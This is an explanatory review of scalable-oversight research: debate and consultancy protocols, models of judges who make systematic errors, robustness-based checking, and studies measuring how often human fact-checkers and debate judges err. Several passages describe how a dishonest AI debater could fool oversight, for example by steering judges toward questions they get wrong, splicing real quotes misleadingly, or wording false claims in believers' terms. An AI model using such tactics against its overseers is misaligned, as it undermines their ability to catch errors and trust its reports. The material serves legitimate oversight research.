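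Physics did correct the mistake, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing usually corrects such errors, though less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on such testing, because they can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether their assessment of it was right. They instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with deliberately planted faults, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the real system. A debate about safety would probably contain leaf claims that require this kind of judgment.

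Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. This is the same selection effect as in the 20-leaf tree, but it doesn't require a dishonest debater. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name.

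The other difficulty is that pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Imagine ten studies, each of which would miss a dangerous system 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and every study misses the danger when it is false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. A judge could rule correctly on ten leaf claims of the form "this study found no sign of danger" and still be far too confident that the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols, including debate, have no good solution to this.

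They nevertheless count scalable oversight as one of the two leading ways to train agents for such tasks. The other is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. Splitting a fuzzy task could still be worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, even when some parts are fuzzy too. Nobody has established how often that is true of alignment research.

Irving had already conceded, in the comments on his 2025 protocol, that a bias shared by the judges can make the answer wrong even if debate works exactly as intended. He was particularly worried about automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". But he thought a well-designed protocol might withstand some kinds of systematic error.

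## The view that oversight can tolerate mistaken judges

People who hold this view accept that judges make mistakes and that most judges may share some of them. They try to design oversight that still reaches the right final answer. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the judge were wrong on a limited but arbitrary set of questions. Irving sketched an answer in May 2025 in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

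### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Irving starts from the full computation that a debate is meant to shorten, like the procedure M in the safety case. He models the person at the leaves as an oracle that returns a probability distribution over answers, since people don't always answer the same question the same way. If asked whether 1,007 is prime, it might say yes with 70% probability.

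Asking several times removes random slips, but for 1,007 it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The computation has to avoid the mistake by using a different question, such as whether 19 times 53 is 1,007. Irving thinks this demands a lot of the full computation. He instead assumes a computation that would be safe if judges made no mistakes, or only random ones, and looks for a debate rule that makes it safe with real judges.

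No rule can help if the judges are wrong about everything, so Irving assumes a limit on their mistakes. He fixes a distribution μ that specifies how often each question comes up, and assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from it. He also assumes that nobody knows which questions those are. If developers do know where judges go wrong, they can deal with those questions separately. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

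### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, as before, but Bob now also chooses a set of questions on which he can overrule the judge. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer, true or false. His set may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions, weighted by how often they come up under μ.

Letting a debater change some of the judge's answers protects the result from the judge's mistakes. Suppose Alice's claim is false and she would win only because the judge is wrong about something. By assumption, the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob can include all of those questions in his set and restore the correct answers, and Alice loses. Bob can always do this, though he may find an easier way to beat her. Alice can therefore win only if her conclusion would stay the same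 whichever answers Bob changed, up to his limit.

For example, if 1,000 leaf claims are all equally likely to come up and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers. In the example of the 99 papers, Alice wins if the judge finds that 66 support her, because Bob would have to change 17 answers to destroy her majority. She loses if the judge finds only 59, because ten changes are then enough. The passport argument loses even if the judge is right about everything, because Bob needs to overwrite only the answer about processing times.

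The rule therefore rejects some true claims to guard against false ones, and it rejects more than the fraction ε suggests, because the judge may already be wrong about ten answers when Bob changes another ten. If 66 papers support Alice, ten mistaken rejections and ten overwritten answers leave her with 46, and she loses. She would need 70 to be sure of winning.

All this assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. A real Bob can overrule the judge only on a set of questions he can describe efficiently. He might be able to describe "composite numbers that look prime", but not mistakes scattered without any pattern. Irving's intuition is that something useful still holds for limited debaters, though he isn't confident. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which he and two colleagues published the following month, deals with limited debaters but treats the human oracle as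 correct.

Bob's set is also impractical, because it would need an entry for every question that anyone might put to the judge. Irving replaces the set with a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, taken after Bob has seen the question under debate. When the debate reaches a leaf, Cliff decides whether to overrule the judge there. The protocol then resets Cliff so that he can't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. It also tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often. If he let the judge's answer stand on 300 questions in a row, this would show with 95% confidence that he overrules less than 1% of the time, and the test would take no human time.

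The drawback is that Cliff has to work out in advance what he would say about any leaf the debate might reach. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, since different branches can lead to the same question.

### The questions that debaters choose

Irving names as a weak point that he hasn't said which questions μ describes. It could describe the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters give them, and these may be very different.

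Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter. If a debater learns to steer 60% of debates into that 1%, the judge is wrong at least 60% of the time. Irving warns that debaters could concentrate on an "alien distribution" of such questions, so a low error rate on normal questions doesn't make the protocol safe.

Measuring Bob's limit against normal questions would solve part of the problem, because Bob could then overrule the judge on all of that 1%, however often the debates ended there. But somebody would have to know how often each question normally comes up, and Irving points out that we may not. Unfamiliar subjects would also be a problem. Claims about the inner workings of a new AI system hardly ever come up in normal life, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them while using almost none of his limit, and Alice could never win an argument about that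 system.

The alternative is to apply the limit to the questions that come up in debates, which developers can identify by watching their trained debaters. But developers would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about claims that Alice may have picked because people get them wrong. That is much harder to believe. The error rate could also rise with further training, as the debaters discover new mistakes to exploit.

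A debater may be able to cause mistakes as well as find them. In a comment under Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that people err more when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, for instance by flattery, and that a manipulated judge's mistakes may be predictable. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues identify bias from judges' own beliefs as a source of systematic error in oversight. Irving's model ties each mistake to a question, so it doesn't cover a judge who would have answered correctly if Alice had put the same question differently.

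### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, raised two objections in the comments. The first was about how to choose ε. Irving had asked for an assumption that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that there were roughly two options, one of which was to use a larger or more expert team where that gives more accurate answers. If developers also know μ, which he called hard, they can draw questions from it and compare ordinary judges' answers with the team's to get some idea of ε. If the team makes the same mistake as the judges, the estimate of ε will be too low. The method therefore works worst for the systematic errors that the protocol was designed to handle.

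Irving's other option was to set ε by how much error the task can tolerate. Developers would choose a task, such as AI safety research, and raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", but he expects developers to have to set many safety parameters this way. They would learn how much error their arguments can survive, but not how much error their judges make, and the safety guarantee holds only if the judges' error is no larger than what the arguments can survive.

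Dai's other objection was that hardly any arguments may survive Bob's overwriting. He offered an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. In it, the judge is an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one particular program, and μ treats all programs as equally likely. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. The same thing happens to the 99 papers if the pool contains a million claims instead of 1,000. Bob can then overwrite 10,000 answers, so Alice loses even if all 99 papers support her.

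Dai assumed that Bob picks his set after seeing the question under debate, and asked whether this was right. In the version with Cliff, it is. Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε, and the objection still looks serious for the rule as he wrote it. The more questions μ covers, the smaller the share of them that any one debate depends on, and the more easily Bob can overturn that debate. Limiting μ to one research field would let more arguments survive, but the judge would have to be reliable within that field, including on its hardest questions.

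### Counting mistakes within one argument

One way to avoid Dai's second problem is to count only the answers that a particular argument uses, however many other questions people might be asked. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers change. If 66 of the 99 papers support Alice, she keeps her majority even if any 16 answers change. Her argument is therefore robust to errors in about 16% of its answers, while the passport argument is not robust to any.

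Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require that a result based on human judgment not depend on just a few answers. People make mistakes, so a result that does "is not very meaningful". They suggest that many tasks could be made robust to these mistakes through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question.

Robustness also lets a judge check an AI system's work without an opposing debater. The system commits to an answer for every leaf. If its conclusion is wrong, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong too, so the judge will soon find one by checking leaves at random. If ε is 1%, about 300 checks will catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind can exist for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

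In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made the method more efficient by saving the system's state and restoring it between questions, so that no answer can depend on what the judge asked elsewhere. They tested it on computations that made up to 67 million queries to an image classifier, and the checker typically needed about 76 answers. The test involved no human judges, and because they chose robust computations, it doesn't show how many ordinary arguments are robust.

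This way of counting still leaves two problems. First, mistakes can cluster. If most judges wrongly distrust a research method that 20 of Alice's 66 papers use, they will reject all 20, and she will lose her majority. Second, random slips start to matter when a judge makes many checks. In the three-layer version of the 99 papers, the debate has to run at least 64 times to give Bob a good chance of exposing a false claim. If a single loss is enough to defeat Alice's answer and the judge slips on 5% of leaves, an honest Alice survives all 64 debates only about 4% of the time. Li and colleagues don't face this problem, because in their model whatever the judge answers is correct.

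### Checking one detail at a time

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the judge's mistakes in its model. A person questions a single AI system about a fixed claim and checks one detail in each round. Nobody argues the other side, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate.

In the main example, the system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must hold, which is 100 requirements for ten sessions. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails and the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds some evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once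 there is enough, or rejects it if the rounds run out first. The organiser may also ask for clarification, but the answers don't count as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues need two numbers for each round:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. For the schedule it is 99%, since there may be only one conflict among the 100 requirements.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the system has said so far.

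They cautiously assume that a false claim passes whenever the person gets the check wrong. The claim therefore passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

In Zhang and colleagues' first theorem, the person chooses in advance an acceptable risk of accepting a false claim, say 5%. The theorem guarantees that the chance of ever accepting one is no higher than that, even if the system adapts its answers to the person's questions. The person starts with one unit of evidence. Each passed check multiplies it by a fixed amount, and a failed check reduces it to zero. Zhang and colleagues set the multiplier so that, if the claim is false, the evidence doesn't grow on average. The person accepts the claim only if the evidence reaches 20 units, because a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins.

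The second theorem is about true claims and requires an honest system and enough rounds for the evidence to reach the threshold. In each round, the system has some chance of giving an adequate answer, and the person has some chance of checking it correctly. Multiplying these chances over all the rounds gives the lowest possible probability that the person accepts the claim. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent.

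### Why more checks also cost true claims

Every extra check is another chance to expose a false claim, but also another chance for the person to reject a true one by mistake. The table applies the two theorems' bounds to a check that exposes a false claim half the time, for a person who carries out 90% or 99% of checks correctly. It assumes that the system always answers adequately.

| Checks that must pass | False claim accepted, at most (90% correct) | True claim accepted, at least (90% correct) | False claim accepted, at most (99% correct) | True claim accepted, at least (99% correct) |
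|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 50.5% | 99% |
| 3 | 17% | 73% | 13% | 97% |
| 5 | 5% | 59% | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% | 0.1% | 90% |

Suppose we want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Any number of checks from five to ten meets both targets for the person who is right 99% of the time, but no number is guaranteed to meet both for the person who is right 90% of the time.

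The schedule is much harder to check, because a random check may have only a 1% chance of finding the conflict. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a false schedule to 5%, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one is then practically zero. To guarantee that 80% of true schedules are accepted, the organiser could get no more than about one check in 1,350 wrong. The claim about the 99 papers is easier to check. A random check of one of Alice's 66 papers exposes a false majority about a quarter of the time, so a person who is right 99% of the time needs only 11 passed checks to reach the same 5% risk, and accepts a true claim at least 89% of the time. The arguments that can tolerate a few wrong answers are therefore also the ones that need few checks.

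Splitting a task can still be worthwhile when the whole is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues use the example of multiplying two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. They assume that a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong result. Five quick randomised checks, which together take the same effort, reduce that risk to 3.3% and accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. Four checks would leave too much risk, and six would reject too many correct results. But this advantage depends on numbers they made up for illustration. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, redoing it also met their limits on both kinds of error.

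Zhang and colleagues' c is a stricter assumption than Irving's ε. Since ε is an average over questions, a debater can do damage by steering towards the ones judges tend to get wrong. In contrast, c has to hold at every point in the conversation, even if the system gives accurate answers in a form that is deliberately hard to check. This removes the gap between normal questions and the ones a debater chooses, but it makes c very difficult to measure. Zhang and colleagues say that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is no evidence that c holds. They also limit the model to claims that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover value judgments such as whether warmth matters more than wilderness.

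No people took part in their simulations. One language model defended an answer while another questioned it and decided whether to accept it. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones unchanged. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. The judging model didn't follow the prescribed checks or the rule for accepting a claim, so these results don't test the theorems. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment having people review the same claims either all at once or detail by detail, with the same total time. They say that people's ability to do such checks reliably "remains untested".

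## How often people misjudge a single fact when they can look it up

A judge with a search engine can check whether expedited passport service takes two weeks. Most of the evidence on how well people do such checks comes from research designed to measure how often AI systems make things up. Researchers split a long AI answer into atomic claims, each meant to assert only one thing, and have people look up each one. An atomic claim is about the size of a factual leaf claim, but the person checking it doesn't hear arguments from anyone trying to win.

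### Turning an answer into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure that later studies built on. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each sentence into short claims, and people corrected the result, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. One sentence listing television shows in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared became eight claims, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on which system wrote them.

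Each claim then has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" without knowing which film it was. The claim therefore has to be rewritten, usually by a language model, and the rewriting can change its meaning. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI answer in which the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The extracted claim included the price drop without the condition. Four people examined 451 claims extracted by the same method, and the researchers concluded that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of those had lost a condition. A judge who looks up such a claim competently can still reach the wrong verdict on the original answer, but the fault then lies with whoever built the argument tree.

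Finally, annotators look for evidence and label each claim. For FActScore, they used English Wikipedia and marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. "Not supported" covered claims that Wikipedia contradicted or didn't mention. "Irrelevant" included claims that depended on an unsupported one. For example, the annotators found no support for one of Garcia's television appearances, so they marked the claim that the programme was a TV show as irrelevant.

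### Annotators who could use only Wikipedia

Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test. Two freelancers labelled each claim in a tenth of the data. They agreed on about 91% of these claims, ranging from 96% for claims written by the least accurate of the three AI systems to 88% for claims written by one that searched the web. Min and colleagues attributed 21% of the disagreements to plain mistakes by annotators, so the comparison exposed mistakes on about 2% of the claims. One annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which Wikipedia mentions in a table on the England team's page. Most of the other disagreements were about how to read a claim or how strictly to judge it.

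A different check found more mistakes. Min and colleagues took 30 claims by the web-searching system that annotators had marked as not supported, and found that three of the labels were wrong. One of the mislabeled claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which is on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on Arbore's. That is an error rate of 10%, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The sample contained only rejected claims, so it can't show how often annotators accept a false one, which is the error a dishonest debater needs a judge to make.

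In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced an automated checker called SAFE. A language model rewrites each claim to stand alone, decides whether it is relevant, runs several Google searches and judges whether the results support it. The researchers tested SAFE on the FActScore biographies and re-examined disagreements between its labels and the human ones. According to Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

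This comparison probably makes people look worse than they are. The annotators had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could draw on anything Google found. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a claim could therefore be judged wrong if another website did. Min and colleagues had already searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found that three were true. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Wikipedia didn't mention but Google Books listed. SAFE's developers also settled the disagreements themselves, and an outside referee would have been more convincing.

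### Annotators with the whole internet

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three university students each label 786 claims from 18 AI-written biographies as supported or unsupported, using any source they could find online rather than only Wikipedia. The students first had 40 minutes of training and practised on 50 examples. The labelling took about ten hours, so even if each student worked for all ten, they averaged at most about 46 seconds per claim.

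All three students agreed on 685 of the claims, or 87%, and any two of them agreed on about 91%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77. Together, these figures imply that the students marked roughly three-quarters of the claims as supported. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 63% of the time, and the students' 91% is about three-quarters of the way from there to perfect agreement.

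The simplest way to turn this into an error rate is to assume that the majority was always right. On each of the 101 claims that split the students, one student disagreed with the other two, so 101 of their 2,358 labels (4.3%) would be wrong.

Counting a student who disagreed with the others as wrong is too harsh if that student had a reasonable case. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 disagreements and attributed only 24% to plain mistakes. For example, the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has won a Konex Award, but his Wikipedia page doesn't say so clearly, and some of the students overlooked it. In most of the other cases, the students differed over the wording or how strict to be. For instance, they could reasonably disagree about whether the pharaoh Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by fighting off invaders while the economy struggled.

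If the same share holds for all 101 disagreements, plain mistakes caused about 24 of them. If only one student was mistaken each time, about 1% of all the labels were plain mistakes. If two were mistaken each time, about 2% were, and the majority verdict was wrong on about 3% of the claims. Either way, the rate is low for people who spent less than a minute on each claim.

The error rate on false claims, which were in the minority, could still be much higher than the average. If all 101 minority labels came from students who accepted a false claim, the students were wrong about 15% of the time on false claims and never on true ones. The Konex example shows that they also rejected true claims, so the real rate on false claims is presumably lower. But Zhao and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately, and a debate about a false leaf depends only on how often judges accept false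 claims.

These were also easy claims. Zhao and colleagues, like Min and colleagues before them, chose biographies because they contain specific statements that people can verify.

### Carelessness, missing evidence and misreading

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that nobody had tested SAFE's accuracy outside biographies. They took their own claims from biographies, everyday chatbot conversations, and AI answers on subjects such as history and science. Such claims tend to be longer than FActScore's, which average seven words, while a sample from answers to "explain it simply" questions averaged 12.

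Song and colleagues gave each annotator a claim and up to ten Google results, each with a title, link and snippet. The annotator marked the claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Three people labelled the same 50 claims. All three agreed on 41 of them, two of the three agreed on another seven, and all three chose different labels for the remaining two. Their kappa was 0.73, slightly below that of Zhao and colleagues' students, although Song's annotators had three labels instead of two.

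Song and colleagues found four causes for the nine disagreements:

- An annotator made a mistake. One person accepted the claim that Luis Guillermo Rivera had written literary criticism because of a snippet about a different man, the Venezuelan critic Guillermo Sucre.
- The claim or the evidence was ambiguous. One claim listed traits that "can be chosen", such as eye colour. A snippet explained that parents "could" in theory select embryos for such traits. Two annotators thought this was enough, and the third thought that "could" didn't establish "can".
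- The claim was long and complex. According to one claim, winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A person can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other.
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly. One claim was that the disposal of radioactive waste is aimed at ensuring public health. A snippet from US regulations listed protecting the general population from releases as a safety objective, and one annotator seems to have missed the connection.

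Nine cases are too few to show how common each cause is. Separating carelessness, missing evidence and misreading is still useful, because a fix for one may not help with the others.

Careless mistakes are the easiest to fix. The annotator who confused Rivera with Sucre had the right evidence on the screen and could have avoided the mistake by rereading the name. The other two annotators read it correctly, so a majority vote would have given the right label.

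Voting helps much less when the evidence is hard to find, because the annotators may all miss the same source. An annotator who reads only Arbore's page won't learn about the newspaper job, however carefully they read it. A debate could do better here than a fact-checking study, because a debater who knows about Gasalla's award can show the judge where it is listed.

For many claims, though, there may be no decisive evidence to show. Song and colleagues' annotators marked 42% of 320 claims as inconclusive and less than 3% as contradicted. The researchers then checked 15 of the inconclusive claims more thoroughly. Two were too vague to check. They settled one, that Google maintains the programming framework Angular, by reading a full web page instead of the snippet. With further searching, they found weak evidence against another, about how batteries discharge, though this depended on how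 the claim was read. The other 11 remained open.

Song and colleagues combined "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label because contradictions were so rare. That is sensible for scoring AI answers, but in a debate it would favor whoever denies a claim. For example, Song and colleagues couldn't settle from search results whether Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. If Alice says they did, Bob could win simply because the judge finds no evidence either way, even though the claim may be true.

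People misread evidence after they have found the right source, so searching for more sources won't settle whether "could" means "can". More careful reading may not settle it either. Somebody has to reword the claim or explain how the evidence bears on it. Dividing the claim again may not help, since the karate claim loses its point once the victory and the reputation are separated. Automated checkers misread evidence too. SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, apparently because its total of 50 nominations across all awards appeared repeatedly in the search results.

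### Agreement is not accuracy

Most of these figures measure whether people agree, not whether they are right. If all three students had overlooked Gasalla's award, they would have agreed perfectly, and their kappa would have been slightly higher. Agreement can only reveal mistakes that some annotators make and others don't, so it can't reveal systematic errors, which most of them share.

Zhao and colleagues had no separate answer key for their 786 claims, so they treated the students' majority verdict as the truth and graded automated checkers against it. SAFE disagreed with the majority on about 122 claims and their own checker, BAFE, on about 84, and every disagreement counted as the checker's error. If the students were wrong on a quarter of those 84, that would be 21 mistaken verdicts, or 2.7% of all the claims. Some of these verdicts would be unanimous, so a review of the students'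 disagreements could not have caught them.

We can estimate the students' accuracy from their disagreements if we assume that each student errs independently and equally often on every claim. An individual error rate of about 4.5% would then produce the 101 splits, and the majority would be wrong on only about 0.6% of the claims. But an award that one student can't find in 46 seconds is probably hard for the others to find as well, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The 0.6% is better treated as the error rate that voting could achieve if people made only random slips.

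Measuring annotators' accuracy requires knowing the correct answer independently of them. Findeis and colleagues ensured this by planting errors. They had a language model write two answers, most about five sentences long, to each of 100 factual questions. In one of the two, they changed one to three facts, such as names, numbers or dates, and tried to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. In one pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower has nine storeys in one answer and eight in the other.

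Three people compared the answers in every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons a tie, and in the rest they preferred the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time. If a coin toss had settled the ties, they would have been right about 72% of the time. An AI annotator built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could search the web and picked the more accurate answer about 81% of the time. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o reached 78% without any tools and only 80% with them.

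So people were wrong on nearly a quarter of the pairs they didn't call a tie, while a few per cent of labels were in dispute among Zhao and colleagues' students. The two figures measure different skills. Findeis and colleagues' annotators first had to notice a wrong number somewhere in two similar texts, whereas in a debate the opponent would have pointed it out. The annotators may also have tired, or let the writing influence them. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier research in which a confident tone affected how many factual errors people noticed.

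Planted errors of this kind would make a good test of leaf judgments if researchers showed people one claim at a time. Half the claims could be true and half altered, and each person could have a search engine and a fixed amount of time. This would measure accuracy directly and show whether people more often accept false claims or reject true ones.

### Claims that an opponent has chosen

A dishonest debater would look for false claims that a search wouldn't expose, but nobody picked the claims in these studies to fool the person checking them. The biographies contained whatever errors the AI systems happened to make, and Findeis and colleagues altered ordinary facts.

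In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn wrote step-by-step checking procedures with debate in mind, based on advice for fact-checkers and reference librarians. Dunn then looked for false claims that would pass them. The lightest procedure required one reputable source, and the strictest required several, plus another that the judge had to find independently.

Even the strictest procedure accepted the claim that "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" (paranormal knowledge of future events). Dunn found apparent support in a reference dictionary, a news article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics at respectable institutions. The judge's own search would not have helped much, because sources like these dominated the results. Dunn suspects this happens because believers use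 the word "precognition" more than sceptics do. A debater could exploit this by phrasing a false claim in terms that mainly its supporters use.

Dunn was the only person to try the procedures, and counted a source as supporting a claim whenever a reader could reasonably take it that way. The precognition example therefore shows that a careful procedure can fail, but not how often real judges would be fooled. Many judges would reject the precognition claim on common sense alone. Dunn did not let judges cite common sense in support of a claim, because it varies so much from person to person. A judge may also have no common sense to rely on for the less familiar claims that a debate might end in.

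## What debate and consultancy experiments show about disputed facts and quotes

The annotators in the fact-checking studies had no opponent, but in debate and consultancy experiments, the person choosing the evidence is trying to win and may be defending a wrong answer. Much of the evidence on how human judges cope with this comes from hidden-text studies, in which the debaters have read a story and the judge hasn't. Hiding the story gives the debaters an advantage that stands in for expertise. The researchers also have an answer key, because other people have already read the same stories without a time limit and answered the same questions.

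### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University between February and August 2023. The 19 participants acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve came from the university's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They completed 413 sessions: 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, and 163 sessions in which the AI system GPT-4 did the arguing.

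The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time, and left out those that a sentence or two could settle. The judge saw the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers had most often called the best decoy. Since the stories were fiction, general knowledge was little help, and in 91% of debates the judge's initial confidence in each answer was within five percentage points of 50%.

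Both debaters submitted opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, which the software matched to the story and highlighted. A consultant had twice as much space. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could ask questions, and decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round.

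In the sessions between people, judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% accurate in consultancy. The highest achievable accuracy was probably below 100%, because debaters who had read the stories sometimes thought the official answer was debatable or wrong. For example, neither answer to a question about two doctors' specialties was correct. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings to estimate a maximum of 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above the debate result.

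The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed. The result was about as strong after they adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been correct with those about 88% of the time, slightly more often than in debate. Judges struggled because they couldn't tell which kind of consultant they had. If a consultant produced no evidence for the other answer, the consultant might have been hiding it, or there might have been none.

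Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies. In final verdicts, the average gap was 11 percentage points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies, but above 90% they were too confident in both. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. This is a problem for oversight because developers would most want to rely on the confident verdicts.

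Overconfidence can sharply lower a judge's score, which was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Giving the correct answer a 50% chance scores −1, while giving it only 5% scores about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The average consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start, despite being right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the gap between −1.24 and −1, but even without it these judges would have averaged no better than −1.

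### What a verified quote settles

In "The Cool War", one of the stories, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The question was why he did it. The wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and a genuine quote supports it. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. During the sale he pockets one of their invoices. He later leaves it in a stolen car, and the Cubans are arrested.

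Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on this question. In the debate, the honest side quoted the line about the invoice in the car and a report that the Cubans said a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The judge went from 70% confidence in the wrong answer to 99% in the right one. In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns and kept returning to the line about a disturbance. The judge asked for evidence on the other side and for the opening and closing passages of the story, then chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The consultant had mentioned the arrests and quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never said what Pashkov did with it.

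A verified quote settles whether certain words are in the story, but not whether Pashkov meant them or whether a later scene changes their meaning. The sentence about the invoice is true and relevant, but a judge who doesn't know about the car can't see why it matters.

Debaters can also mislead by joining real quotes with their own words. In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the dishonest side linked two verified fragments from the story with the word "would", which made a character seem to state an intention.

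The software recorded where in the story each quote came from, so a patient judge could notice gaps between quotes and ask for the missing text. One judge did this in a consultancy on a story about convicts who have their bodies altered to work on other planets. The missing text described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by being altered, which supported the answer the consultant was arguing against. The judge got the question right, but Michael and colleagues say this was unusual for consultancies.

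### Two experiments in which debate did not help

Earlier experiments with the same reading test had been discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question with the full story in front of them. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw short quotes chosen by two writers defending opposite answers, and in a third they saw the quotes and an argument from each writer. Accuracy rose from 63–70% with the story alone to 72–74% with the quotes, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (68–72%). The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the incorrect answer option.

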